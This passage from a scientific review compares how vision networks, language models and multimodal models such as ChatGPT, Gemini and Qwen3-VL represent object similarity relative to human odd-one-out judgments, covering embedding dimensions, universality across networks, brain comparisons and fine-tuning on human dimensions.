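The visual bias appeared in all five networks that Mahner and colleagues tested, but five networks are too few to show what vision networks in general share with people, or which parts of their training matter. In larger comparisons, some researchers start from the human dimensions and measure how well each network captures them. This works for any network but misses properties that people don't use. Others extract dimensions from each network separately and measure how often the same ones reappear.

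### Scoring networks on one human dimension at a time

In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted people's choices by the 45 VICE dimensions. They kept only the triplets that VICE predicted correctly, so that a perfect network could match all the remaining choices instead of about 67% of them. For each triplet, they added up the weights of the two objects that people kept together on each dimension, and assigned the triplet to the dimension with the largest sum. In the SPoSE example, the lobster and the tomato have combined weights of 2.0 on "food", 1.9 on "red" and 1.2 on "animal", so their triplet would count towards "food".

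Adding the weights is a rough rule. If two objects have weights of 2.2 and 0 on "animal" and 1 each on "toy", the rule selects "animal" because its sum is larger, although only "toy" makes them similar. Some triplets in each group may therefore have little to do with that group's dimension.

For each triplet, the two images whose activations had the highest cosine similarity counted as the network's choice of most similar pair. The networks that generally matched people's choices best were trained on images with captions or, in one case, on JFT-3B, a very large private collection of photographs. But the ranking changed from one dimension to the next, which an overall accuracy score would hide. On an animal-related dimension, networks trained on ImageNet did worst and caption-trained networks did well. On the vehicle dimension, some ImageNet networks did best and caption-trained networks were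 among the worst.

A network with low accuracy may still contain relevant information that is too weak to affect its choices. The invented activations below show how this can happen.

| Object | Round with a handle | Used in sport | Sport signal tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis racket | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Frying pan | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Football | 1 | 1 | 3 |

With the original activations, the racket has a dot product of 9 with the pan and 4 with the football, so the network pairs it with the pan. Tripling the sport signal raises the racket's dot product with the football to 12, so the network pairs those two instead, as people do.

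Muttenthaler and colleagues learned a linear probe for each network, a transformation that can strengthen, weaken and mix its activations. They fitted it to human choices about some of the objects and tested it on choices about others. With these probes, the results were more consistent across dimensions. Caption-trained networks and the JFT-3B network did best on almost every dimension, while AlexNet (an early image classifier) and the compact EfficientNets did worst. The gap was especially clear for sports-related objects, possibly because captions mention games and players, while sorting photographs into categories only requires a network to tell a golf ball from a tennis ball.

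The researchers also predicted the weights on each human dimension directly from the activations. For most networks, the predictions explained more than 70% of the variation in the leading dimensions, but they were worse for dimensions that mattered less to people's choices. Noise could explain part of this decline, because fewer choices depend on a minor dimension, which makes its human weights less certain.

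Even after the transformation, the caption-trained and JFT-3B networks matched only 60–61.5% of all human choices, compared with about 64% for VICE. The caption-trained networks performed similarly even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data alone would close the gap. All of these networks date from 2022 or earlier.

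### Predicting human similarity for new photographs

*A high-throughput approach for the efficient prediction of perceived similarity of natural objects* (2025) turned this idea into a tool called DimPred, which estimates how similar people would find photographs that no one has judged. It works in two steps:

1. Ridge regression predicts a photograph's weights on the 49 SPoSE dimensions from a network's activations. The tool sets negative predictions to zero.
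2. For every pair of photographs, the tool uses these weights to calculate the probability that people would keep the pair together, averaged over all possible third photographs.

The researchers tried 53 networks, and versions of CLIP came out on top. The table gives the highest correlations between predicted and human similarities.

| Photographs | Best single network | Eight best networks combined |
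|---|---|---|
| The 1,854 THINGS objects | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Two new sets of 48 photographs | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Three mixed sets from other studies | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The first row is the easiest test, because it uses similarities calculated from the SPoSE embedding, which are smoother than people's judgments. The second row uses new choices, and one of its two sets shows objects that are not in THINGS. The studies in the third row used other tasks, such as arranging pictures on a screen, so the dimensions also seem useful beyond odd-one-out choices.

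For comparison, 763 people rated the two sets of 48 photographs on the 49 dimensions, with about 19 ratings per dimension for each photograph. The similarities calculated from their ratings correlated at 0.80 and 0.84 with people's choices. A single CLIP network reached 0.81 and 0.85, so it recovered the dimensions about as well as a small group of people. Averaging the raters' and the network's predictions raised the correlations to 0.86 and 0.88. Averaging would not have helped if both had made the same errors, so they probably relied on somewhat different information.

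DimPred did poorly when all the photographs came from one category, such as animals or furniture, with a best correlation of 0.54. It did better than ordinary RSA in only 73 of 265 comparisons, according to the main text, although a figure caption reverses this count. The 49 dimensions mostly separate categories, so two chairs get similar weights on nearly all of them. The raw activations may still distinguish the chairs, but DimPred discards whatever the 49 dimensions don't cover.

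### What the reviewers questioned

One of the paper's three *eLife* reviewers objected that the correlations came without noise ceilings, which makes it hard to tell how much a model could still improve. We can roughly estimate the ceiling for the two new sets of 48 photographs. The results for the original 48 THINGS objects imply a ceiling of about 0.95. Each pair in the new sets appeared in about 84 usable trials, compared with 115 for the original objects, which would lower the ceiling to about 0.94 if people's choices were equally consistent. The best result of 0.90 would then be fairly close to it.

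Another reviewer asked whether the networks already contain a human-like structure or whether the regression imposes one. The reviewer suggested testing this by shuffling the human weights and seeing whether the networks could learn the shuffled values too. With thousands of activations and only 1,854 photographs, a regression could probably come close to fitting them. But it would fail on new photographs, because the shuffled values would be unrelated to what the pictures show.

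DimPred's success on new photographs is therefore good evidence that the networks contain information about these dimensions, but not that the networks themselves group images by them. A regression can pick out a weak signal, as in the tennis racket example, and might predict many other properties equally well.

The reviewers also doubted that accuracy on ordinary photographs would carry over to line drawings or to images designed to expose differences between networks and people. One reviewer was unsure what the paper claimed about how similar networks and brains are, since many quite different networks got similar results. The researchers replied that they intended DimPred mainly as a resource rather than a way to gain strong insights into how networks resemble people. They planned to add noise ceilings where possible and to consider a shuffling test.

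### Measuring how often a dimension reappears

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* extracted dimensions from 162 networks to find out how they group images without human guidance. These include 99 convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters as VGG-16 does, and 51 transformers, which relate patches of the image to one another. Some networks learned to classify photographs, some learned from captions, and others learned from unlabeled images.

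The researchers showed each network 22,248 photographs, 12 for each THINGS object. They calculated a similarity table from each network's penultimate layer and used symmetric factorisation to extract 50 dimensions per network, or 8,100 in total. Because every network has the same number of dimensions, the dimensions of any two networks can be paired one to one. Using 10, 30 or 100 dimensions instead hardly changed which networks had the most in common with the others.

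Each dimension then received a universality score, calculated in four steps:

1. Compare the dimension with those of another network, using the squared cosine between their weights on the photographs. It is 0 if no photograph has weight on both dimensions and 1 if the weights are proportional.
2. Pair the 50 dimensions of one network with the 50 of the other so that the total agreement is as high as possible.
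3. Correct each value for chance.
4. Repeat this for the other 161 networks and average the results.

The correction matters because none of the weights are negative, so even unrelated dimensions overlap a little. Dimensions with weight on many photographs overlap most. To measure this, the researchers shuffled the photographs in the other network's table 1,000 times and repeated the pairing each time. They took the value that only 5% of the shuffled matches exceeded, called a, and corrected the real value s as follows:

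corrected value = (s − a) / (1 − a), or 0 if this is negative

A dimension with s = 0.40 and a = 0.10 gets a corrected value of 0.33, while a denser one with the same s but a = 0.30 gets only 0.14. The correction does not remove all chance matches, since about 5% of them pass the threshold, and dimensions made from random noise average 0.03.

The scores of the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, and the networks averaged 0.20. Two fits to the same network typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most universal dimension reached only 64% of that level. Because the score is an average, a value of 0.5 could mean that half the networks have exactly the same dimension and the rest have nothing like it, or that all of them have a rough version of it.

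One-to-one pairing also lowers the score when one network uses several dimensions for a property that another captures in one, because that single dimension can match only one of them. This seems to matter little for the rankings, since scores correlated at 0.98 with the originals when the researchers let several dimensions share a match.

The ranking of networks by average universality is also stable across image sets, correlating at 0.81 with the ranking from ObjectNet, which shows objects in cluttered scenes and from unusual angles. But it correlated at 0.89 with the ranking from a standard measure of overall similarity between networks, so the average score adds little to existing methods for comparing whole networks. Universality is mainly useful for identifying which dimensions the networks share.

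### What the shared dimensions represent

The researchers grouped the 8,100 dimensions into 1,059 clusters and had online participants label one dimension from each. For each dimension, participants saw the 64 photographs with the highest weights, at most one per object, and decided whether the photographs shared a meaning, a look, both or neither. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check, which left 432 participants.

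The majority label was "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions but only 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% were semantic or both semantic and visual, and about 16% were only visual. The share that was only visual stayed roughly constant at all levels of universality.

A dimension whose top images show prepared food had a universality score of 0.30 and was labeled semantic. One for green plants scored 0.29, and all ten raters labeled it both semantic and visual. A dimension for round, dial-like objects scored 0.15 and was labeled visual, while one with no apparent theme scored 0.01.

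The labels of individual dimensions are less certain than this overall pattern. When the researchers randomly split a dimension's raters into two halves, the halves typically chose the same majority label only 57% of the time. They agreed least about mixed dimensions, where raters who did not choose "both" divided almost evenly between "semantic" and "visual".

The 12 photographs of each object allowed a further check that needed no raters. If a dimension represents dogs, all 12 dog photographs should have similar weights. If it represents greenness, their weights should depend on how much grass is in the picture. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation in weights was between objects. In the least universal tenth, about 71% was between photographs of the same object. (A figure caption misprints the first result as variation within objects.)

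Variation between objects isn't always semantic. Colour, for example, can vary consistently between objects, as lemons are yellow in nearly every photograph. The researchers therefore also predicted the weights from the objects' names, using a text model and WordNet, and from simple image statistics such as brightness, colour and edges. Dimensions that the names predicted better tended to be more universal, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.68, while the correlation for the image statistics was almost zero.

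This is good evidence that the shared dimensions aren't just simple visual features, but they could still reflect more complex ones, such as the typical shape of a four-legged animal. When three language models described the same photographs, the visual content of their descriptions correlated with universality at 0.40, and the semantic content at 0.64. Many shared dimensions, like the one for green plants, seem to combine a kind of object with its usual appearance.

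### How much the training matters

To find out what makes a network's dimensions universal, the researchers compared networks that differed in only one respect. They corrected the p-values for multiple tests, except in the comparison of caption collections.

| What varied | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 | No significant difference (p = 0.33) |
| ImageNet with 1,000 or about 21,000 categories | 12 | No difference (p > 0.99) |
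| Collection of captioned images | 7 | Scores varied less than in a random group of seven (p = 0.009) |
| Training with captions, images alone or both | 9 | Lowest with captions alone, but not significant (p = 0.43) |
| Method of learning from unlabelled images | 10 | Higher for "contrastive" methods, but not significant (p = 0.065) |
| Visual task | 23 | Clear differences (p < 0.001) |

Neither the number of parameters nor ImageNet accuracy was reliably related to universality. The researchers conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality, and describe it as a general property of learned visual representations.

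The evidence for this is strongest for size, ImageNet accuracy and the number of ImageNet categories. It is weaker for the training method, where the comparisons involved only nine or ten networks. The estimated effects were large, so the lack of significance may reflect the small samples. The reported figures imply that the correction multiplied the p-values by five and that, without it, the result for contrastive methods would have been significant (p ≈ 0.013).

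The visual task clearly mattered in a comparison of networks that had the same architecture and learned from the same images, but were each trained on a different task, such as estimating depth or removing noise. Those trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions. However, all the networks in this comparison scored low, with group averages between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full collection. In another comparison, a network trained only on faces scored 0.06, about half as much as similar networks trained on varied objects. Shared dimensions therefore seem to come from many kinds of broad training but not from narrow training.

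Networks with random weights also show the need for training. Their dimensions scored only 0.05 when compared with those of the trained networks. But the untrained networks averaged 0.22 when compared with one another, slightly above the average for trained ones. Networks can share dimensions simply because they process the same images in similar ways, so finding a dimension in many networks doesn't by itself show that it is useful or human-like.

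### Universal dimensions and human choices

Networks with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting people's odd-one-out choices (r = 0.76) and the activity of cells in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques (r = 0.74). To see which dimensions were responsible, the researchers split each network's 50 dimensions into the 25 most and 25 least universal. The more universal half predicted both kinds of data better. The table shows the average results for human choices, along with those from Muttenthaler and colleagues.

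| Basis of the prediction | Human choices matched |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% |
| Least universal half of a network's dimensions | 37% |
| Most universal half | 42% |
| All 50 dimensions | 44% |
| Caption-trained and JFT-3B networks with a linear probe | 60–61.5% |
| VICE, fitted to human choices | About 64% |

The universal half does almost as well as all 50 dimensions, but its accuracy is only about a quarter of the way from chance to the noise ceiling of about 67%. Most of what people use in these choices is therefore missing from the universal dimensions or is weighted wrongly in them. The probed networks did much better, partly because the probe could adjust the strength of each signal. They were also among the best networks available, while the 44% is an average over the whole collection.

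The correlation of 0.76 could come from a group of narrowly trained networks that do badly on both measures, even if universality matters little among ordinary networks. Among untrained networks, universality also correlated with how well a network predicted human choices (r = 0.67), although these networks predicted the choices correctly only 35% of the time. Untrained networks showed no such relationship for the macaque recordings (r = 0.06), so the link between universality and brain activity depends more clearly on what networks learn.

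A dimension can be human-like without being universal, so these results need not conflict with the finding by Muttenthaler and colleagues that training data and objectives strongly affect how well networks match people. For example, a caption-trained network that groups sports equipment together agrees better with people, but this dimension will not score highly for universality if most other networks lack it.

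The researchers also tested whether making networks more human-like would make their dimensions more universal. They compared nine networks with versions further trained with AligNet, the method that builds human similarity judgments into vision models. Universality rose in eight of the nine, from an average of 0.20 to 0.26. Accuracy on human choices rose from 48% to 58%, and predictions of macaque activity also improved.

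This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the same networks were measured before and after a change, but the cause of the increase is still unclear. In AligNet, a network learns from a "teacher", another vision model that researchers have already adjusted to human judgments. If the teacher's dimensions were fairly universal before this adjustment, copying them could raise a network's score regardless of the human data. Training the same nine networks with an unadjusted teacher would show whether the human data contributed to the increase.

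### Why shared dimensions are semantic but whole networks lean visual

The semantic character of the universal dimensions is compatible with the visual bias that raters found in VGG-16, because a network's similarities depend on all its dimensions, including those that few other networks have. The researchers removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the network's similarity table. This loss had almost no relationship with universality (ρ = 0.01 across all dimensions), so model-specific dimensions contribute about as much to a network's similarities as universal ones do.

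Suppose a network has a universal dimension for food and a model-specific one for shiny, curved surfaces, and both affect its similarities equally. Comparing it with other networks highlights the food dimension. But for a glazed cake, a loaf of bread and a silver teapot, the shine that the cake shares with the teapot may affect the network's similarities as much as the cake and the loaf both being food.

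This accounts for only part of the difference between the studies, because raters found most model-specific dimensions uninterpretable, not visual. In VGG-16, they had found less than 9% of the dimensions unclear. The two studies differed in several ways that could explain this:

- The VGG-16 raters were experts, while the later study used members of the public.
- VICE discards dimensions with too little support, while the later method always extracted 50.
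- The later study allowed only one photograph per object, so participants could not rely on several pictures of the same thing.

Some of the dimensions labelled "neither" may also be visual. When participants disagreed with a majority label of "visual", they chose "neither" 43% of the time, more often than any other label. The researchers suggest that people may not recognise subtle textures as a shared property.

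Purely semantic labels made up only 19% of those in the penultimate layers, but the share of semantic dimensions within a typical network is probably higher. Participants rated one dimension per cluster, so a food dimension found in 100 networks could count once, the same as a dimension found in only one. This makes the low figure weaker evidence of a strong visual bias.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) cites *Universal dimensions of visual representation* by Chen and Bonner (2025) among earlier work showing that structure shared across networks matches human visual cortex better than model-specific structure does. The 2026 study, which Bonner co-authored, agrees with this finding. It also describes what the shared dimensions contain and extends the comparison to human choices.

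One of DimPred's reviewers asked whether universal dimensions like those of Chen and Bonner would predict human similarity as well as the 49 human dimensions. The 42% accuracy of the universal half suggests that they would not without reweighting, although that figure comes from a different set of dimensions.

The researchers have released the dimensions of all 162 networks, including VGG-16, so others could check whether VGG-16's odd grouping of animals with cages and mesh also appears in the other networks. If it does, networks probably commonly learn this grouping from photographs. If it doesn't, the grouping is more likely a quirk of VGG-16 or of the method used to extract its dimensions.

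## Recovering dimensions from language and multimodal models

Mahner and colleagues had to calculate VGG-16's choices from its activations, because the network can't answer questions. Large language models, which learn from text to predict the next word, can do the odd-one-out task more directly, since a researcher can type in the question and read the reply. This works even for commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot inspect. Multimodal models can judge the same photographs that people do.

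In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested the language model ChatGPT-3.5 and the multimodal model Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 on the 4.7 million triplets that people had judged. ChatGPT received the objects as text and Gemini received them as photographs. The researchers then fitted SPoSE to each model's choices and compared the resulting dimensions with the 66 human dimensions.

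### How the question can distort the answer

For ChatGPT, the researchers replaced each photograph with the object's name and a short definition from WordNet, Google or Wikipedia. They asked the model which object was the odd one out and told it to answer first and explain afterwards. They showed Gemini three photographs side by side and told it to focus on the objects and to guess if it did not recognise one. A program then extracted the chosen object's name or position from the reply. When Gemini refused to answer because it classed an image as sensitive, the researchers used a form of image replacement.

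Definitions can influence the choice because they often name a category. E and colleagues give the examples of a strawberry, defined as a "sweet fleshy red fruit", and a flask, defined as a "bottle that has a narrow neck". Such definitions give a model each object's category, but give its colour only if they mention it. Du and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect that descriptions of the photographs would bring a language model's choices closer to people's.

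E and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a newer multimodal model, on the same photographs with two prompts. When the prompt asked for only the answer, 37–41% of the model's choices matched people's, compared with 33% for guessing. When it asked the model to reason step by step first, 52–55% matched. A low score can therefore reflect the prompt as well as what the model has learned.

Models may also choose an object because of its place in the list. Suppose a model would leave out the dog in 90% of trials if order had no effect, but in 20% of trials it picks whichever object comes first. If the order is random, the model leaves out the dog 79% of the time, so its preference looks weaker than it is, just as careless clicking makes human preferences look weaker. If the order is fixed, for example alphabetically, the model leaves out the dog 92% of the time when the dog comes first and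 72% when it doesn't. A fixed order could therefore create similarities that have nothing to do with the objects.

Du and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, to 0.01. At that setting, a model should give nearly the same reply every time. But when they repeated 1,000 triplets 14 to 25 times each, the noise ceiling was only 65.1% for ChatGPT and 73.8% for Gemini. The ceiling for people was 67.2%, so ChatGPT's answers to the same triplet varied about as much as answers from different people.

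The researchers describe using the same prompt for every repeat, which leaves this variation unexplained. The objects may have changed places between repeats, in which case the low ceilings would mean that many answers depended on the order. Otherwise, the commercial services must have been less predictable than expected at that temperature setting.

### The dimensions of ChatGPT and Gemini

Each model's embedding has 66 dimensions because Du and colleagues kept the top 66 to match the human embedding, so the equal numbers are not a finding. They had already removed near-duplicates by keeping only one of any two dimensions that correlated above 0.4. Predictions of similarity stopped improving at about 60 dimensions for both models and for people.

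| Measure | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the system's own held-out choices | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling for those choices | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Share of the gap between guessing and the ceiling | 74% | 74% | 91% |
| Correlation with the system's own measured similarities | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Objects assigned to the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
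| Dimensions needed per object for 95–99% of performance | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

The accuracies in the first row measure how well each embedding predicts new choices by the system it came from, not how often ChatGPT or Gemini agreed with people. The third row shows that the dimensions describe the models less completely than they describe people, missing about a quarter of what is predictable in each model's choices but only a tenth of what is predictable in people's.

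Many of the dimensions were stable across seeds. For ChatGPT, 37 of the 66 had an average correlation above 0.90 with their best matches in 20 other fits, and none averaged below 0.51. Gemini's dimensions were less stable. Only 31 averaged above 0.80, the threshold for a reproducible dimension in the tests of VICE, and one averaged 0.22.

Du and colleagues counted the model dimensions that correlated with a human dimension at more than 0.4, and found 31 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini. A correlation of 0.4 across 1,854 objects would rarely arise by chance, but it is a loose standard for calling two dimensions the same, because one accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. With an even lower threshold of 0.2, the three systems had 38 dimensions in common.

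Ten of the study's authors looked at the 12 top images for each dimension and wrote labels of one or two words, and the lead authors then chose a final name. All three systems had dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport. ChatGPT often drew finer distinctions than people did, with separate dimensions for wild animals and livestock, vegetables and fruits, and frozen treats and hot drinks. Its choices also produced a headwear dimension with no direct counterpart in the human list.

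Gemini's dimensions divided some human ones and combined others. The human dimension for fluids corresponded to two Gemini dimensions, "container" and "fluid-related". The human dimensions "animal-related" and "disgusting" both corresponded to a single Gemini dimension for insects. Gemini also had dimensions for round things, grainy things, stacked things and large numbers of small things.

### Missing colours

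ChatGPT's embedding had no dimensions for colour or shape. Gemini's had some for shape but none for red or black, even though Gemini had received the photographs. These gaps affected individual choices. In one published example, people grouped objects by "red", while ChatGPT's choice depended on "protective". Du and colleagues found the dimensions most relevant to a choice with the removal test that Mahner and colleagues had used.

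The comparison with ChatGPT is uneven because people saw pictures while the model read words. In the study of object nouns, the choices of people who read words also yielded no dimensions for colour or texture. ChatGPT may therefore lack colour dimensions because of the form of the task rather than a lack of visual experience. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing language models with people's choices about nouns. Gemini's lack of colour dimensions is harder to explain by the form of the task, since its task closely resembled the human one.

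When experts sorted the dimensions into visual, semantic and mixed, both models had a larger share of semantic dimensions than people did. Image-recognition networks have a smaller share than people do. In the same study, SimCLR, a network that learned from unlabelled images, had almost no semantic dimensions.

Newer models have since replaced ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. Du and colleagues ran a preliminary test of GPT-4 on only 2,171 triplets, to limit cost, and still found clear differences from people. They also tested two small open models on every triplet of the 48 objects from the human experiments. Similarities derived from Llama 3.1's answers about object names correlated with people's at 0.51, and those derived from Qwen2-VL's answers about photographs correlated at 0.70.

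Because these two models are open, the researchers could also calculate choices from their activations. These choices had a correlation with people's choices of 0.49 for Llama 3.1 but only 0.42 for Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's activations came from the part of the model that processes images, before the language part. Its answers may have been more human-like because the language part added knowledge about the objects. Analyzing either part alone would give a misleading picture of the whole model.

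### Comparison with face- and place-selective brain areas

Du and colleagues also compared the embeddings with brain activity. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a collection of brain scans of people looking at photographs of everyday scenes, and analysed the four participants who had completed every session. ChatGPT and Gemini had not judged these scenes, so the researchers estimated each scene's weights in three steps:

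1. They took CLIP's responses to the THINGS photographs and object descriptions.
2. They fitted a ridge regression that predicts the weights on each dimension from these responses.
3. They applied the regression to CLIP's responses to the scenes.

They then compared the similarities between scenes with the similarities between patterns of brain activity. The human and Gemini embeddings matched brain activity better than ChatGPT's did, especially in areas that respond strongly to particular categories. These include the fusiform face area, the extrastriate body area, and two regions that respond to places, the parahippocampal place area and the retrosplenial cortex. Across the brain, ChatGPT's embedding reached about 60% of the human embedding's performance and Gemini's about 85%.

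In a second test, the researchers used the weights to predict the response of each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. ChatGPT's embedding now performed 90% as well as the human embedding, and Gemini's nearly matched the human one. The results probably differ between the tests because the second can strengthen or weaken each dimension separately for every voxel. ChatGPT's dimensions seem to contain most of the relevant information but with the wrong emphasis, like those of a vision network before researchers add a linear probe.

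Both results depend on CLIP. All three embeddings described the scenes only through 66 weighted sums of CLIP's responses, so CLIP may have supplied much of the match with the brain. CLIP cannot explain all of it, though, because the human and Gemini embeddings also did better than an embedding fitted to CLIP's own similarities. The choices evidently helped pick out the parts of CLIP's responses that matter for these brain areas. But the test does not show that Gemini would respond to the scenes as the brain does.

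### What a language model learns about appearance

ChatGPT may know what objects look like without using that knowledge to pick the odd one out. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined the activations of LLaMA3-70B, an open model trained only on text. They showed it descriptions of objects paired with the right words, then gave it a new description and had it supply the word. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" should lead to "moon". With 24 example pairs, the model produced the exact word 89% of the time.

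The researchers used the model's internal response to each description to compute similarities between the THINGS objects and predict people's choices.

| Source of the similarities | Human choices matched |
|---|---|
| FastText word vectors | 43.5% |
| Sense vectors | 49.7% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 52.4% |
| Noise ceiling | 67.7% |

LLaMA3-70B did best, but its accuracy was only a little more than halfway between chance and the ceiling. It was less than three percentage points ahead of the sense vectors, which date from 2016. The same activations were enough to assign 90.6% of objects to the right category, so the problem was not a lack of category knowledge. The model did worst on triplets where people had relied mainly on colour or texture.

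As with the vision networks, the information might have been present but too weak to affect the similarities. The researchers checked this by using regression to predict the human dimensions from the activations. The predictions were worst for colour, followed by texture and shape. Xu and colleagues conclude that language may be an inefficient way to learn such properties, or may not convey them at all. They compare this with research on people blind from birth, who infer much of what they know about colour and whose knowledge of it differs markedly from that of sighted people.

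Brain scans of people looking at THINGS photographs showed a similar pattern. The human embedding explained activity in early visual areas that LLaMA3-70B's responses did not. The two overlapped most in higher visual areas, where the model's responses also explained a small amount of activity that the human embedding did not.

The same weakness appears when people rate properties directly. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. Models trained only on text matched people on properties that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not on those that do. Models also trained on images agreed with people better.

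### Comparisons with newer models

A much larger comparison found no such benefit from images. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 open models on 128 of the THINGS objects. The researchers collected 35,000 answers from each model about which of two objects was more similar to a third, and fitted a 30-dimensional embedding to them. Models with multimodal training matched people no better than text-only models did, and slightly worse after the researchers accounted for other differences between the models.

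This is consistent with the results for Gemini, because the models in this comparison received only the names of the objects. Any visual information a multimodal model used had to come from its training. The suite also contained few multimodal models.

Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of how well a model matched people. Larger models also matched people better on average (r = 0.45), but size no longer had a significant effect once the analysis included the other features. Instruction tuning may bring a model's knowledge closer to people's or simply help the model answer the question. The measure uses only the models' answers, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The main results held when the researchers replaced the objects with 213 words for emotions.

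Studdiford and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, which matched people less well than several open models with much lower scores on standard benchmarks. FastText, a far simpler method, also did surprisingly well. GPT-5.4's modest result may be partly due to the prompt, which asked for only the name of an object. E and colleagues had found that Qwen3-VL matches people much less often when its answers are restricted in this way.

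The study can't show which dimensions a model shares with people. To compare two embeddings, the researchers rotated, shifted and rescaled one to fit the other as closely as possible, then measured the variance explained. Because of the rotation, a model could score well without having a dimension for "red" or "animal". The comparison did show that models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food.

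*Human and machine perception of material similarities* reports a smaller experiment in which GPT-4o agreed with people on 47% of triplets drawn from 32 pictures. An embedding fitted GPT-4o's choices considerably better than people's, and six dimensions were enough to account for all of the model's choices. GPT-4o's choices therefore followed a regular pattern, but one that differed from people's.

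These comparisons show that newer models still differ from people. But none of them fits a sparse, non-negative embedding to a newer model's choices, so they do not show whether these models differ from people on the same dimensions as ChatGPT and Gemini did.

### Training a model on the decisive human dimension

If researchers know which dimensions people rely on, they can try to teach them to a model. E and colleagues did this by training Qwen3-VL on 80,000 triplets. For each triplet, the model had to produce an explanation and then the human choice. A language model had written each explanation from the human dimension most relevant to the triplet. To preserve Qwen3-VL's other abilities, they added about 229,000 examples of general tasks to the training data, such as describing photographs and spotting differences between them.

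They tested the models on 453,642 held-out triplets, with an estimated noise ceiling of 68.7%.

| Qwen3-VL model | Answer only | Step by step | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

Training improved all three models, but the gain over step-by-step reasoning was between 0.8 and 4.7 percentage points, and the largest model gained least. All three ended up about two-thirds of the way from guessing to the ceiling, while the human embedding itself predicts about 64% of choices. E and colleagues suggest that performance was limited because each explanation uses only one dimension and because the 80,000 triplets are about 2% of those available for training.

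Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained on data from many psychology experiments, matched 52.0% of the choices. Its developers designed it for experiments that can be put into words, so it may have done worse partly because it could not use the photographs.

The held-out triplets are new combinations of familiar objects. With 80,000 triplets and 1,854 objects, each object appears in about 130 training examples on average. The test therefore shows that the models learned something general about these objects, but not that they would judge unfamiliar ones in a more human way. Leaving some objects out of training entirely would test this.

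E and colleagues also varied the training material to test whether the explanations mattered. The table shows agreement with people. The Qwen2.5-VL figures come from a sixth of the held-out triplets.

| Training material | Qwen3-VL (4 billion) | Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None (step-by-step reasoning) | 53.4% | 56.6% |
| Name of the dimension | 42.8% | Not tested |
| Human choices alone | Not tested | 56.2% |
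| Generic reasoning | 47.6% | Not tested |
| Explanations based on the dimension | 56.8% | 59.3% |

The explanations worked better than any alternative, although the researchers tested each alternative on only one model. The most useful comparison is with choices alone, which keeps the human answers but removes the explanations. It suggests that the explanations added about three percentage points. Part of this gain may come from extra information about people, since the decisive dimension comes from an embedding fitted to millions of choices, not just the 80,000 in the training set.

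The effect on general abilities was mixed. On MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, scores rose by 3.1 to 4.3 points. On MMBench, which tests a range of visual skills, they fell by 1.6 points for the smallest model, less than 0.1 for the middle one and 3.6 for the largest. The smallest model's score for spatial relationships dropped from 67% to 49%. The general examples made up three-quarters of the training data, so they may have caused some of these changes. Training a model on those examples alone would show how many of the changes they caused.

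The researchers also report that the trained model's activations became more similar to brain activity in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Their brain maps can only show increases, because they set every decrease to nearly zero before drawing the maps. They say the decreases were tiny.

### Repeated text and written reasons

Language models can't have produced most of these results just by copying what people have written about similarity. Their training text contains many lists of fruits, tools and animals, and may even include the human odd-one-out choices, which researchers have published online. But few people have written about a random triplet such as a corset, some bacon and a piggy bank, and a model that had memorised the human choices would match more of them than the 37–55% that Qwen3-VL matched before its special training.

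A subtler version of the objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that a model might pair a lemon with a banana because texts mention both as fruit, without representing anything about how they look. The missing colour dimensions are consistent with this. But people also learn much of what they know about categories from language, so relying on text doesn't by itself make a dimension unlike a human one. Researchers could learn more by using invented objects that have no familiar name or category and are described only by properties such as colour, material and use.

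ChatGPT's explanations are poor evidence of what its odd-one-out choices depended on. It had to name the odd one out before explaining its choice, and models of this kind produce text in order, so the explanation cannot have caused the answer. This does not affect the 66 dimensions, because Du and colleagues derived them from the choices alone.

The trained Qwen3-VL models give their reasons before their answers, so the reasons can influence the answers. E and colleagues argue that this lets people check a decision against a known human criterion. The training examples give reason to doubt this. The language model that wrote the explanations was given the objects and the dimension, but not which object people had chosen as the odd one out. In the example with a corset, bacon and a piggy bank, it wrote that only the bacon has much to do with food. That explanation makes the bacon the odd one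 out, but the example gives the corset as the answer.

The automated judge found that about 30% of the explanations did not logically support the human choice. A model trained on these explanations may learn to write a plausible paragraph about one dimension but base its choice on something else. Researchers could test for this by changing the written reasons before the model answers. If the choice depends on those reasons, replacing a paragraph about food with one about colour should often change the answer.

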